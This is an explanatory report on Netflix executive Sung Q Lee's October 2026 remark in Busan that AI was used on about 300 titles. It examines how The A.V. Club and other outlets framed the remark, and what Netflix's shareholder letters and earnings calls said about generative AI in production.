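# Netflix executive Sung Q Lee's October 2026 remark on AI in about 300 titles

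## What Sung Q Lee said in Busan and how it was reported

On Saturday 10 October 2026, Sung Q Lee, who runs production for Netflix in the Asia-Pacific region, told an industry panel in Busan, South Korea, that film-makers had used artificial intelligence (AI) in making about 300 Netflix titles. Netflix counts each film or series as one title, whatever its length. Dennis Perkins reported the remark the next day in *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec*, an article for The A.V. Club, an American site that covers film and television.

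Perkins quotes Lee only listing the stages of production at which crews use AI and giving a number. Perkins does not quote Lee telling viewers that they have already watched AI-generated content. The A.V. Club added the "you" in the headline and the references to ingesting and boasting.

Lee's wording also comes second hand. Perkins credits the figure to The Hollywood Reporter, a trade publication, and nothing in his article suggests that he was in Busan himself. Lee may well have said more than the few words Perkins quoted, and the quotations below are accurate only if The A.V. Club copied them correctly. Lee did not misspeak about the number, since Netflix had already given investors a count of "roughly 300" titles for 2026 in July, as Washenko (2026) reported at the time in *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year*.

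### Lee's words, and the terms in them

In the longest quotation from Lee, he said crews use AI for pre-visualization and production design, for "working out set-dressing concepts ahead of time", and also "in editing and of course in VFX". The A.V. Club prints "AI" in square brackets at the start of the quotation, which usually means an editor supplied the word to make the quotation readable on its own. Lee presumably said "it", or something similar, after a sentence that Perkins does not reproduce.

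That matters a little, because "AI" covers several things. The dispute over AI in film and television is mostly about generative AI (Netflix writes "GenAI"), which is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from examples and instructions. Crews also use older kinds of machine learning, for instance to follow an object from frame to frame so that an artist can paint it out. The quoted sentence does not distinguish between the two.

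The jobs on Lee's list also differ greatly in how directly their results appear on screen. Pre-visualization produces rough images or animation that a crew uses to plan shots before filming, and viewers do not normally see them. Production design settles how the world of a film looks, and set dressing adds objects such as curtains and coffee cups. Lee spoke here of "concepts" worked out "ahead of time". If a designer asks an image generator for twenty versions of a 1970s kitchen and carpenters then build one of them, the production has used generative AI, but the audience sees a real kitchen.

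Post-production is the work that follows filming, such as editing, sound and visual effects. Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists create or alter after filming and place in the finished picture, such as a larger crowd, a creature or a sky of another color. Anything AI makes at this stage can end up in the final footage, which viewers see, unlike the sketches and plans a crew uses along the way. Using AI in editing doesn't always put generated images on the screen, since an editor might use it only to find and sort takes rather than to change what is in a shot.

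VFX is the only item on the list that plainly concerns images made for viewers. Lee's "of course" suggests that he thought it the least surprising item, which gives the headline some support. But his sentence describes how crews use AI in general. In the words Perkins quotes, Lee does not say what share of the 300 titles used AI at any of the stages. Perkins notes in a parenthesis that Lee did not give the audience a list of the films and series he was counting.

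Perkins quotes even less of Lee's wording about the number of titles. Only "about 300" is in quotation marks, and the rest of that sentence is in Perkins's own words.

### Creative Asia and the AI panel

Lee was speaking at Creative Asia, a day of talks and training that Netflix runs for early-career film-makers at the Busan International Film Festival. It has grown quickly. The first edition drew over 130 film-makers, according to Netflix's *Supporting APAC Creators* (2024), and the second drew over 250 people, including press and industry figures, according to Netflix's *Creative Asia at BIFF 2025* (2025). More than 400 emerging film-makers took part in the third, according to 홍 (2026), *넷플릭스, 부산국제영화제서 K콘텐츠 성공 비결 공유*, a ZDNet Korea report based on Netflix's announcement after the event. The day is now an official part of the festival, and in 2026 the organizers brought in two partners,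 the Asian Film Commissions Network and the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which Jhoo (2026), in *Busan film fest, Netflix expand Creative Asia workshop to record scale*, describes as an organization representing the major US studios.

The festival ran from 6 to 15 October, and Netflix booked the Grand Ballroom of Dongseo University's Centum Campus for its one-day event. A long queue had formed at the entrance by early morning, according to 남 (2026), in *BIFF #6호 [화보] 단 하루 열리는 영화 학교, 넷플릭스 크리에이티브 아시아!*, a report for the Korean film magazine Cine21. Industry professionals and working creators filled the seats. The three masterclasses, three panels and two workshops ran from ten in the morning until five.

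Lee was speaking to people who made films or hoped to, and a list of the departments already using AI was practical information for them. A young production designer, for example, could learn from it what a Netflix crew might expect of her. The headline is aimed at subscribers, who would read the same list differently because they want to know what they have been watching.

Netflix and the MPA co-hosted the session on AI, "AI in Filmmaking: New Tools, New Possibilities", according to the program in Netflix's 16 September press release, *Creative Asia Returns to BIFF*. Shackleton (2026), who attended the panel for her newsletter on the Asian film business, names the same hosts in *BUSAN 2026*. Neither host was neutral, since Netflix uses the technology and the MPA is a trade body for the studios.

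Lee was a speaker on this panel, which the film critic Youn Sung-eun moderated. His role is easy to mistake because he had led the panel on production at the previous year's Creative Asia, where his guests were a Korean producer, the head of a Thai company and a Japanese intimacy coordinator. In 2026 he also spoke in a masterclass on filming locations.

Netflix's program lists Lee as senior director of production for APAC (Asia-Pacific). A year earlier, the company had described the job as covering the region except India, an exception the program omits. Perkins does not limit the 300 titles to any region, and the number matches the one Netflix had given investors, so Lee was most likely repeating a company-wide figure rather than counting his own department's work.

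Lee shared the panel with Kang Yun-sung, a Korean director, and Kimball Thurston, chief technology officer of the visual effects studio Wētā FX. Kang directed the crime film *The Outlaws* and, with the AI film-maker Kwon Han-seul, *Run to the West*, which opened in Korean cinemas in October 2025. Its promoters presented it as the country's first film to use AI at every stage of production. Kang talked about his next project, *The Gulf of Aden*, and put the expected saving from AI at around 40 percent. Perkins doesn't mention Thurston and refers to Lee and Kang as "both speakers".

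### From the panel to the headline

Perkins writes that about 300 Netflix offerings have arrived on the service "in the past few years". He does not present that phrase as a quotation, so readers cannot tell whether it came from Lee, The Hollywood Reporter or Perkins himself. In July, Netflix had given roughly the same number for part of a single year. If Lee did mean several years, he was giving a far lower rate of AI use than Netflix had reported three months earlier. It seems more likely that the phrase is a loose paraphrase.

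According to Perkins, Lee and Kang both suggested that East and West differ over AI, and that the fuss about a useful tool comes mainly from Hollywood. He paraphrases them here and quotes neither. If the paraphrase is fair, it is the closest thing in the article to a dismissal of the critics, though those critics would be people who work in American film, not viewers at home.

The rest is Perkins's reading of Lee's manner and meaning. He writes that Lee "essentially chuckled at viewers' principled stands" against AI. The word "essentially" shows that this is a characterization. Perkins does not report that anyone laughed, and he quotes nothing from Lee about viewers' objections. "Ingested" turns a remark about how crews work into one about what audiences have taken in, perhaps unawares. "Boasts" attributes a tone of voice to Lee, and it conflicts with the last line of the article, where he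 has "let slip" that AI is getting into what people watch without their knowledge. The line under the headline is much more careful. It says that some 300 productions employ the technology "according to one executive", which is close to what Perkins can document.

None of this makes the piece dishonest. It is openly opinion as well as news, it is hostile to AI from its first sentence, and anyone who reads past the headline can see which words are quoted. But people can see a headline without the article, and this one is phrased as reported speech.

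Other accounts of the same panel suggest a more cautious tone on stage. Netflix had announced beforehand that the speakers would discuss "the essential role of human-first creativity". 홍 reports that Kang and Thurston said AI makes production more efficient and takes over repetitive work, but the human touch is still essential where emotion is concerned. That report follows Netflix's own announcement, so it is weak evidence of the panel's tone. Shackleton's account is better evidence because she attended. She also went to a panel in Busan hosted by Kling AI, which makes video-generation software, and was struck by how much the messaging had changed since the year before. She covers both panels under the heading "We Still Need Humans".

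The fullest of these accounts is Rafael Santos's article for the Brazilian outlet ANMTV, *Netflix revela uso de inteligência artificial em cerca de 300 títulos*, published on 13 October. The headline means "Netflix reveals use of artificial intelligence in about 300 titles" and doesn't mention boasting or viewers. Santos paraphrases the same list of stages and gives the same figure, but doesn't say what period the 300 titles cover. He reports that Kang worried that automating creative steps could leave fewer professionals involved and weaken the collaboration that film-making depends on, and that Thurston complained that AI tools have trouble reproducing colors accurately. According to Santos, Lee closed the session by saying that new tools would keep changing production and by stressing the importance of stories that people conceive and tell. Those closing remarks don't rule out that Lee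 was bragging, but Perkins's article omits them.

Santos names no source, however, and may have worked from the same Hollywood Reporter article as Perkins. If so, their agreement on the figure and the list does not independently confirm either.

Santos does add one example that favors the A.V. Club headline. Lee gave no list of titles, but the examples on the panel included *Glory*, an Indian Netflix series whose makers combined visual effects with generative tools to create scenes with large crowds. Lee said such tools can help productions keep sequences they would otherwise cut for lack of money or time. Crowds of that kind appear in the final footage, so if Santos has the example right, viewers saw images that generative AI had helped to make. Perkins could have used this example but does not mention it.

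## Netflix's case for AI as a production tool

Lee's reported point in Busan, that AI can save sequences a production would otherwise cut, is also central to what Netflix tells investors. Budgets and delivery dates force film-makers to give up much of what they would like to shoot. If software makes it cheap to try out ideas before filming, a crew can spend its money on the better ones, and a modest series can include a crowd or a battle if software makes it affordable. People still write the script, direct the actors and choose which shots stay in, so on this view AI is equipment, like a camera or a lighting rig. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, summarised this view as "Movies are being made by people who make movies" when Netflix (2026) took analysts' questions on 16 July.

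That argument is easier to accept for some of the jobs on Lee's list than for others.

### The five uses Lee named

Lee began with pre-visualization, which directors, cinematographers and effects supervisors rely on to plan difficult sequences. Traditionally, specialist artists animate the sequence with crude 3D figures to show where a car goes, where the camera sits and when to cut. A generative tool can produce a rough moving version from a written description or a few drawings, which lets a director compare more versions. Most of the benefit comes later, on set, because finding out that a shot doesn't work costs far more with a hundred people there than it does on a laptop. The rough animation doesn't appear in the film, but the crew shoots the version the director picked.

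Production designers and art departments use AI to make pictures of places and clothes that do not exist yet. For example, Netflix (2025) wrote in its October 2025 letter to shareholders that the producers of the Spanish series *Billionaires' Bunker* used several generative tools before filming to explore wardrobe and set designs. Such pictures normally stay off screen, but one can become final footage if, for instance, a designer generates a skyline as a sketch and the effects team later puts it outside a window.

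The set decorator handles set dressing, deciding what to buy, rent or make for each room. The concepts Lee mentioned are probably mock-ups of a furnished room, which the decorator then recreates with real objects. But decorators also need posters, book covers and family photographs, and if they print an AI-generated picture and hang it on the set, it will be filmed. It is unclear from Lee's few quoted words whether Netflix crews do this.

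He gave no detail about editing. Besides helping an editor sort takes, AI tools can make placeholders, such as a rough effects shot or a temporary line of dialogue, so that the editor and director can judge a scene before anyone pays for the finished version. Editors are supposed to replace these placeholders later. But an editor might also use AI to lengthen a shot by a second or hide the join between two takes, and viewers would see that result, though they would be unlikely to notice it.

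Visual effects are made by artists at studios such as Eyeline, which Netflix describes as its own company for effects, technology and innovation. In the comedy *Happy Gilmore 2* (2025), film-makers used generative AI to make characters look younger in the opening flashback. They combined it with older machine learning and with volumetric capture, which uses footage from many cameras to build a three-dimensional computer model of a performer.

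Three of the five uses on Lee's list come before filming, where the comparison with ordinary equipment is most convincing. A designer who picks one sketch out of many has clearly made the decision herself. The comparison is weaker for a generated crowd, because the software fills in faces, clothes and movements that perhaps no individual artist chose. Netflix would presumably answer that a director with a thousand extras doesn't choose every face either, and that someone still has to approve the shot.

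### The July 2026 letter to shareholders

In its second-quarter letter to investors, dated 16 July 2026, Netflix (2026) wrote that its "creative partners" were rapidly increasing their use of generative AI, from first concept to delivery. It counted "GenAI workflows" in roughly 300 titles in 2026, with "the largest concentration of work in post-production". The dispute over the count arose because Netflix did not define a workflow.

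Netflix claimed only that post-production had more of the AI work than any other stage, which is slightly weaker than what the press reported. Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, an article for Fortune, put "the bulk" of the use there. Lang (2026), in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*, a report for the animation site Cartoon Brew, wrote that most of the work happened at that stage. Netflix's emphasis still differs from Lee's, and it puts the most AI at a stage where the results can end up on screen.

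Netflix also told shareholders that the tools increasingly produce higher-quality work, faster and at lower cost than traditional methods. The letter gives no figures to support this. Quality is harder to measure than time or cost, and Netflix offered no measure of it for AI work. The letter defines a title's quality by how much members enjoy it, but on Netflix's call the same day, Greg Peters, the other co-chief executive, declined to give details of how the company measures enjoyment because he considers them a competitive advantage. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether audiences like titles made with AI more or less than other titles.

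Netflix has reason to be careful in a shareholder letter because investors can sue over false statements. That is a better reason to trust a number like 300 than a word like "quality".

The three titles Netflix named are *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States. Lang points out that all three are live action. Netflix credited the tools with "highly complex sequences", including enhanced crowds, historical battles and "worldbuilding establishing shots", which are wide views that show where a scene takes place. It did not specify which title used which kind of shot. According to Santos's account of the Busan panel, the enhanced crowds are in *Glory*. The pairings for the other two titles are guesses from their subject matter. *Brasil 70* is about the football team that won Brazil's third World Cup, so it may also have enhanced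 crowds. The battles are most likely in *The American Experiment*, in which the actor Martin Sheen voices George Washington.

The choice of examples helps Netflix. Series made in India or Brazil usually have much less money than a big American production, and a director there who wants ten thousand people in the stands has often had to keep the stands out of the frame. The most attractive part of the company's case is that AI offers these film-makers shots they could not afford before. A Netflix executive might therefore also expect AI to be better received in Busan than in Los Angeles, where crews are more likely to have had the money for such shots already.

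It is unclear how often AI saves a shot in this way. Netflix wrote that productions would "in some cases" have had to leave out key shots and sequences without generative AI. Sarandos said "many of the cases" when he spoke about complicated sequences that afternoon, and said productions would have lacked either the money or the time.

This claim is also in some tension with the claim about lower costs. Suppose a battle costs $2 million with conventional effects and $1 million with AI. A production that had already budgeted for the conventional version saves $1 million by using AI, while one that had planned to do without the battle spends an extra $1 million to include it. Netflix can reasonably call both outcomes good, but the more often Sarandos is right that the shots would otherwise have been cut, the less money AI saves on them.

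### *The American Experiment*

Sarandos gave figures for only one of the three titles, the documentary series *The American Experiment*. Sean Diffley, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, had asked what Netflix was learning from a recent AI acquisition and how much money the technology might save. Sarandos answered that the series contains 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage". He said those minutes "were produced twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options" and let the makers widen the scope of the series in ways that had not been feasible before.

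Gerut and Lang attribute both figures to Sarandos alone, and neither adds anything from the producers or from whoever made the footage. Netflix should know what it paid, but it also had a stake in the figures because it was presenting AI to investors as a way to get more from its spending.

The bigger difficulty is the baseline, which Sarandos described only as "previous options". No film exists of George Washington's lifetime, so the makers of a historical documentary can stage a re-enactment with extras and horses, commission animation, build the scene with conventional effects, or move a camera slowly across a painting. These options vary widely in price, and half the cost of a staged battle could still be many times the cost of filming a painting. Sarandos did not say which option he meant, or whether anyone had obtained a real quotation for it.

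"Twice as fast" is similarly ambiguous. It could refer to hours of work or calendar days, and a studio can often shorten a schedule by adding artists.

The term "AI-enhanced" is also ambiguous. Film-makers might have shot twenty re-enactors and used AI to turn them into an army, or they might have generated whole scenes from a description. Sarandos's phrase fits the first method better, while the Fortune headline, in which Netflix used AI "to produce" the 17 minutes, fits the second.

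Even if both figures are right, they apply to a small part of the series. Gerut reports that it has five episodes. If each lasts between 45 minutes and an hour, 17 minutes is roughly 6 to 8 percent of the total. Battles are expensive, so those minutes might account for a larger share of the budget. If they would have taken a fifth of it, halving their cost would cut the series budget by a tenth. That would be a useful saving, but much smaller than halving the cost of the whole documentary. The director Kang Yun-sung's figure of around 40 percent, from the Busan panel, doesn't establish how much AI saves, because it was a saving he expected.

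The claim is still plausible, because effects work is slow and labor-intensive, and a tool that halved the effort on certain kinds of shot would not be surprising in 2026. But the figures come from a single production that Netflix picked as an example, so they may not be representative of the other titles in its count.

### From *El Eternauta* to InterPositive

Netflix had long used machine learning to recommend titles and in its production technology. Its public case for generative AI in finished pictures began in July 2025 with *El Eternauta* (*The Eternaut*), an Argentine science fiction series. Sarandos told investors then that a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires was the first final footage made with generative AI in a Netflix original. Lang recalls that he also said the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with conventional methods.

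A year later, the comparable claim for *The American Experiment* was a doubling of speed. This lower figure does not show that the tools got worse, because the first covers a single effects sequence and the second covers 17 minutes of a documentary, and the methods they were compared with may have been quite different. Companies also tend to publicize their most impressive result first. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what another production could expect because it covers more footage, though two chosen examples are limited evidence.

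Netflix built up its own capacity in the meantime. It brought its effects and production operations together under the Eyeline name in 2025, according to Gerut. By October of that year it had issued guidance to production partners on using generative AI. In March 2026 it bought actor Ben Affleck's film technology company, InterPositive, for a reported price of up to $600 million. Netflix may spend as much as $20 billion on content in 2026. $600 million is 3 percent of that, so the tools would not have to save very much to repay the purchase.

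Diffley had asked about this acquisition, and Sarandos replied that it was "early days" for InterPositive and that its tools worked alongside those of Eyeline and Netflix's animation lab. Netflix had owned the company for only about four months by then, so InterPositive can hardly account for most of the AI work on the 300 titles.

Diffley also asked whether any savings might reduce the content budget or go into more content and better pay for talent. Sarandos said the money would "likely be reinvested into more content on the service" but did not address pay. According to Gerut, content spending rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025. So when Netflix describes AI as cheaper, it is promising more programming for each dollar, and subscribers are unlikely to see the savings in their bills.

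A unit called INKubator is the hardest thing to reconcile with Netflix's account. Cartoon Brew reported in May 2026 that Netflix was hiring for it, and the job listings described a "GenAI-native animation studio" that would make shorts and specials with experimental AI methods. After the report, according to Lang, Netflix described INKubator as an "artist-led animation incubator" for stories based on properties it already owned. The company added that films from its main animation studio would keep using traditional techniques.

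Both descriptions could be accurate, since artists can lead a studio whose pictures come mostly from software. But a studio that starts from generative AI works differently from a drama crew that uses it to fill a stadium. Sarandos's line about people making movies would still be true at such a studio in the sense that people would be in charge, but AI would no longer be just helping with a film made by other means. Netflix did not identify any animated titles among the 300, so INKubator doesn't undermine what it told shareholders in July. It does suggest that Netflix has ambitions beyond the uses Lee listed in Busan.

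### The October 2026 results

Netflix published its third-quarter results on 20 October, ten days after Lee spoke, and the news coverage focused on other problems. Ortutay and Chapman (2026), in *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*, reported for the Associated Press that revenue rose 12 percent to $12.87 billion but Netflix lowered its forecast for advertising sales. The week before, Netflix had announced plans to lay off about 6 percent of its staff, nearly 1,000 people, as part of wider "organizational changes". It had also replaced its chief content officer, Bela Bajaria, with Peter Rice.

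*Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results* (Stout, 2026), an article for the production trade site RedShark News, covers the shareholder letter and the call. It reports that Sarandos and Peters linked the change of leadership to weak viewing in the United States. The article does not mention AI, so it gives no newer count of titles and no new figures for time and cost. Netflix may still have discussed AI, because a short news story leaves out most of a letter and a call, and Stout may have thought the layoffs more important.

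The results bear on Sarandos's July promise that savings from AI would probably pay for more content. In October, according to Stout, he said Netflix could do better and wanted to raise the standard of its programming, "especially in the U.S." Rice was due to take charge of series and films in every region on 26 October, so how Netflix spends those savings will depend partly on an executive who was not running its content in July.

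## How the press received the remark

In an article for The A.V. Club, Dennis Perkins dismisses the idea that AI is just another piece of film equipment. He opens by calling AI a "creeping scourge" that has already spread to social media, people's photographs and customer service lines. He takes Lee's remark as evidence that it has spread to films and series too.

### The A.V. Club's case

Perkins begins with viewers who take "principled stands" against AI and the growing number of entertainment professionals who speak out against it. He concedes that the professionals are not united, and links to articles about Natasha Lyonne, Paul Schrader and the film *The Brutalist* as "disappointing exceptions".

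Perkins doesn't set out his argument step by step, but it is roughly that people who object to AI can refuse to use a chatbot, whereas they can't avoid a generated crowd in a drama if nobody tells them it is there. In his view, Netflix has in effect made the choice for them, "whether viewers like it or not". He adds that Netflix has been "cagy" about its AI policies and that Lee gave no list of titles. Without a list, subscribers who want to avoid AI have to cancel or risk watching it unknowingly.

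Perkins's other complaint is that the director Kang Yun-sung talks about savings without mentioning the jobs lost to them. In the quotation Perkins gives, Kang said the saving of around 40 percent he expected came from more than replacing computer graphics and effects. "The shoot itself was streamlined", he said, which also shortened the production.

He is also scathing about the results. *Run to the West*, the AI-assisted film that Kang co-directed, "bombed hard" at the box office and with critics, who disliked its visuals among other things. There is a slight tension between this and the claim that AI is reaching viewers without their knowledge, because people notice bad images. Both claims could still be true, since viewers could easily spot generated images throughout a feature film and miss a few touched-up shots in a series.

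The article contains few reported facts: Lee's list of production stages, his figure, the lack of a list of titles, Kang's quotation and the fate of *Run to the West*. Much of the rest is plainly opinion, such as the description of Kang as an "AI-booster" and the gibe about film-makers who want to save a few bucks.

The statements in between sound like facts, but Perkins offers little support for them. One is that Netflix has been cagy. The word links to the site's own explainer on Netflix's guidelines for generative AI, so Netflix was hardly keeping those guidelines secret. In July, Washenko had written almost the opposite for Engadget, saying that Netflix "hasn't made any secret" of its interest in AI. The two descriptions can both be true, because Netflix talks freely about its enthusiasm for AI and the total number of titles, but much less about which titles they are.

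Perkins also says that viewers did not know about the AI. He doesn't discuss credits or labels. His only support is that Lee named no titles, but a speaker on a panel for young film-makers might not list 300 titles simply because it would take too long.

The charge that Kang ignored jobs is accurate about the words Perkins quotes, but ANMTV reported that he also expressed worry about professionals that day. The charge is still partly right, because he doesn't say in either account how much of the 40 percent would come out of people's wages.

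Perkins also makes light of the speakers' suggestion that Hollywood objects to AI more than Asia does. Park (2026) treats the same contrast as a serious question in *South Korean director Yeon Sang-ho revisits AI themes in latest thriller*, an Associated Press interview published in November. She contrasts AI film festivals in South Korea and Japan, and an AI film contest run by South Korea's horse racing authority, with the wariness of Hollywood's unions and film-makers. Her examples show that institutions in the region are promoting AI films, but they are little evidence of whether audiences there want to watch them. *Run to the West* failed in Korean cinemas, although films fail for many reasons.

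### Other coverage in October

ANMTV also led with the 300 titles, in both its headline and first sentence, but its tone is neutral. It reports much more of the discussion. Kang thought AI might revive projects, including science fiction, that producers had given up for lack of money. His team had made the test video for his next film entirely with AI. He said AI images had improved but still conveyed emotion poorly, and Lee agreed that people remain essential for that. Kimball Thurston of Wētā FX said some AI tools assist artists without changing the artists' intent.

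The Brazilian coverage described a conversation about what the tools can and cannot do, while Perkins's piece in The A.V. Club presented two men promoting them. Both accounts could be accurate in what they include. Perkins selected the parts that support his argument, as opinion writers do, and left out the doubts that the speakers themselves had raised.

The Lithuanian news site 15min also put the number in its headline. *„Netflix“ atskleidė dirbtinio intelekto naudojimo mastą* reports that Netflix has "revealed" the scale of its AI use, on almost 300 films. The tone is matter-of-fact, but "films" should be "titles". CBS News' *Netflix says about 300 films have utilized AI* (2026) made the same mistake in July, although its summary describes two of its three examples as series. 15min's opening attributes the figure to company representatives and does not name Lee, so the article may be based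 on the July shareholder letter rather than the Busan remark.

In South Korea, where Lee was speaking, ZDNet Korea mentioned neither him nor the 300 titles. Its report led with Netflix sharing the secrets of Korean content's success and took a favorable tone toward the company. It cited Netflix's statement that Asia-Pacific productions now fill more than half of its global top ten for non-English titles, up from about 30 percent five years ago. One paragraph covered AI, discussing efficiency and the human touch.

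홍's report on Netflix's 12 October announcement does not mention the 300 titles. Either Netflix left the figure out or 홍 didn't think it worth printing. Neither possibility fits well with the idea that Netflix went to Busan to show off the figure, since the announcement was an obvious place to do so.

In the 22 October issue of her newsletter, Streamlined, Shackleton led with the growing number of co-productions between Asian countries and treated AI as the festival's second talking point. The number 300 does not appear in her title, her introduction or the heading of her section on AI. In her title, she calls the new emphasis on humans, which she heard at both the Netflix and Kling AI panels, an "AI Backtrack". The term is skeptical because it implies that earlier claims went too far.

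"Backtrack" may be a little strong, because some of the caution was already there in 2025. *From "Ice Age" to AI*, a report from that year's festival by the Motion Picture Association (MPA), a trade body, described film-makers weighing "Opportunities and Concerns" and said the animation director Carlos Saldanha was only starting to explore the technology's pros and cons. However, the MPA has an interest in making its side of the industry look thoughtful, and Shackleton was comparing the mood of the two years for herself, so her impression deserves more weight.

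AI filmmakers in the United States gave the same message a few days before the Busan panel. Loving (2026), in *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*, reported on a session at TheGrill, a conference run by the trade site TheWrap. The headline includes a call to "unplug" Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated character whose makers promoted her as an actress. Eliza McNitt, a writer and director who spoke at the session, said AI tools help her communicate more clearly with her crew, a use close to the planning work Lee listed.

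Lee's reported comments in Busan match what others in the business were saying that month, but it is hard to know how much to read into this. People who use AI every day may have discovered that it can't do the whole job. They also have good reason to reassure the crews and actors they work with, and a company like Kling AI has a commercial reason not to tell film-makers that its software will replace them.

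### The same figure in July

Most of what Perkins argued in October had already appeared in July, when Netflix first gave shareholders the figure. GamesRadar+'s *Netflix admits to using GenAI* (2026) opens by saying there was "a good chance" that anyone who had used the service that year had watched something made with AI, and complains that Netflix "failed to list" all the projects. Film Stories' *Netflix has used generative AI in around 300 of its films* (2026) says there is a "high" chance that subscribers had seen AI work without noticing. eWeek's *Netflix Says AI Was Used Across 300 Releases This Year* (2026) says viewers may never know where the AI visuals begin or end. In *Netflix is turning your brain to mush*, an opinion piece for Salon, Spilde (2026) warns readers that the shows they are watching "may already be modified by AI".

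Stuff's *Netflix used Gen AI in making 300 titles this year* (2026) notes that Netflix did not say how much it had saved on paying people to do the work.

In July, writers inferred that viewers had probably seen AI images, hedging with "may" and "a good chance". The A.V. Club's October headline stated this without a hedge ("You've already ingested" it) and attributed it to a Netflix executive, which made the July inference look like a new admission.

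The verbs in the coverage gave readers different impressions of the figure. Washenko and Lang both wrote that Netflix "says" it used AI on about 300 titles, which tells readers only that the company made a statement. TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year* and IBC (2026), another trade outlet, used "reveals". That was fair in July, when the number was new, but less fair in October, when ANMTV wrote "revela" about a figure three months old. The "confirms" in ScreenHub's *Netflix confirms around 300 of its programs have used generative AI* (2026) will lead readers to suppose that somebody had already suspected it.

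"Admits" goes further, because people admit to things they are ashamed of or would rather hide. GamesRadar+ and Stuff both used it, and so did TechRadar's *Netflix has admitted to using AI on '300 movies and shows'* (2026), whose writer had "never been more disappointed" and called the announcement shocking. But Netflix had volunteered the number as advertising in a letter to its investors, next to claims about higher quality and lower cost. "Boasts" would have been a reasonable verb for that letter, though it suits the few words that Perkins quotes from Lee much less well.

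GamesRadar+ and TechRadar also reported that the website Kotaku had "obtained" the letter. Journalists normally use that word for documents that were leaked or released under pressure. Netflix publishes its shareholder letters, and Film Stories linked to the PDF. A reader who saw "admitted" and "obtained" together could conclude that reporters had caught Netflix hiding something.

Film Stories uses the neutral "has used" in its headline but then tells readers to brace for "slopageddon", from "slop", a common insult for careless AI-made material. It is still one of the more careful pieces, because it points out that post-production could mean anything from editing to color grading to visual effects. Perkins gives no such warning about what the 300 titles involve. Stuff makes the more serious mistake of telling readers that Netflix used AI "often in outright content generation", when nothing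 in the passage it quotes from the letter supports "often". Readers can discount a writer's attitude but have to take the facts on trust, so an error like this misleads them more than a loaded verb does.

These articles show how a few writers and editors handled the number, but not what Netflix's subscribers think of AI. Perkins invokes viewers' objections without quoting a viewer or citing a poll, and the angrier July pieces mostly express their writers' own feelings. The dozen articles don't each confirm the figure independently, since the July stories all go back to the same letter.

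### Whether Netflix or Lee replied

Neither Netflix nor Lee appears to have replied publicly to the October coverage. Perkins quotes no comment from the company and doesn't mention asking for one. 홍 used an announcement released after the panel, but her report of it reads as an ordinary account of a successful event and doesn't include a reply to any criticism. Companies often ignore a single hostile article, so the silence doesn't mean that Netflix accepted what Perkins wrote.

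The closest thing to an answer came in July, before Lee's remark, when Ted Sarandos said AI would "give creatives better tools to bring their visions to life", according to Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026). A year earlier, according to Film Stories, he had said the aim was to make films and series "better, not just cheaper". Both statements address the fear that AI will push film-makers aside or that Netflix cares only about cost, but they wouldn't help a subscriber who objects to AI and wants to know which titles to avoid.

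## What the figure of 300 titles counts

Netflix's July letter gave a figure of roughly 300 titles "in 2026", while The A.V. Club reported Lee's 300 as covering "the past few years". If "the past few years" means three, the average is 100 titles a year. If Netflix reached 300 between 1 January and 16 July, it was on course for about 550 by the end of December.

Netflix did not give a cut-off date for its count, and reporters supplied their own. Fortune wrote "so far this year" and Lang wrote "in the first half of this year alone". Either could be right, since the letter came out on 16 July but covered a quarter that ended on 30 June.

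The evidence for the October period is much weaker, because it comes from a loosely written paraphrase. Read literally, it means that about 300 Netflix offerings have reached the service in the past few years, with no mention of AI. The context makes the meaning clear enough, but such loose wording is a poor guide to exactly which years Lee had in mind.

### Three readings of Lee's number

The simplest explanation is that Lee repeated the July figure, and that "in 2026" was lost either on stage or in the reporting. ANMTV's account gives this some support. Lee's example of *Glory* and his argument about saving sequences are both in the July letter, so he may well have been working from the company's prepared material. The timing also fits, because he spoke after Netflix's third quarter ended on 30 September and before its results were due on 20 October. Listed companies usually discourage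 executives from giving out new figures in that period, but Lee could safely repeat one the company had already published.

Alternatively, Lee may have been giving a total for several years, as The A.V. Club's wording suggests. That is hard to reconcile with the letter. If film-makers used generative AI on 300 titles in 2026 alone, the total since 2023 or 2024 must be higher, unless they had hardly used it before. They had used it on some titles, including *El Eternauta*, *Happy Gilmore 2* and *Billionaires' Bunker* in 2025. But Lang points out that Netflix had discussed only a handful of examples in public, so perhaps the earlier total was small. Both figures could also be rounded. If there were 280 titles in 2026 and 30 before that, the 2026 figure and the overall total would both be about 300.

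But for the running total to still be about 300 in October, almost no more productions could have started using AI after July, even though Netflix had just told investors that its use was "scaling quickly".

The several-year reading could still be right if Lee counted only titles already on the service, which are the ones the A.V. Club's sentence describes, while the letter also counted unfinished productions. There could then be 300 released titles over several years and 300 titles in the works during 2026. But two separate counts would have to produce the same round number, and the only sign that Lee used a narrower count is the A.V. Club's loosely worded sentence.

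The remaining possibility is that Lee had a new count for 2026 that happened to match the old one. This is unlikely, because at a steady pace the count would have risen well above 300 by October. If it was 300 on 16 July, the 197th day of the year, it would have reached about 430 (300 × 283 ÷ 197) by 10 October, the 283rd day. If the July count stopped at 30 June, as Lang's wording implies, it would have reached about 470.

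Rounding doesn't explain the gap. Even if the true figures were 275 in July and 325 in October, about the widest range that "roughly 300" allows, Netflix would have added only 50 titles in 86 days. At its earlier pace it would have added 120, so the rate would still have fallen by more than half.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption of a steady pace, which could be too high or too low. Netflix bought InterPositive to give creators "a broader set of GenAI tools", according to its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). If creators adopted those tools widely, later months should have added titles faster, which would make a matching October count even less likely.

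On the other hand, a count of separate titles tends to rise quickly and then slow down. A series whose editors were already using AI on New Year's Day enters the 2026 count in January and can't enter it again in August. If half of the 300 titles were already being made with AI when the year began, the other half joined the count at about three every four days, and at that rate the total on 10 October would be about 365. The count would slow more if Netflix included only titles due for release in 2026, because crews would have finished much of the work on them by July. A new count in October might then not be far above 300.

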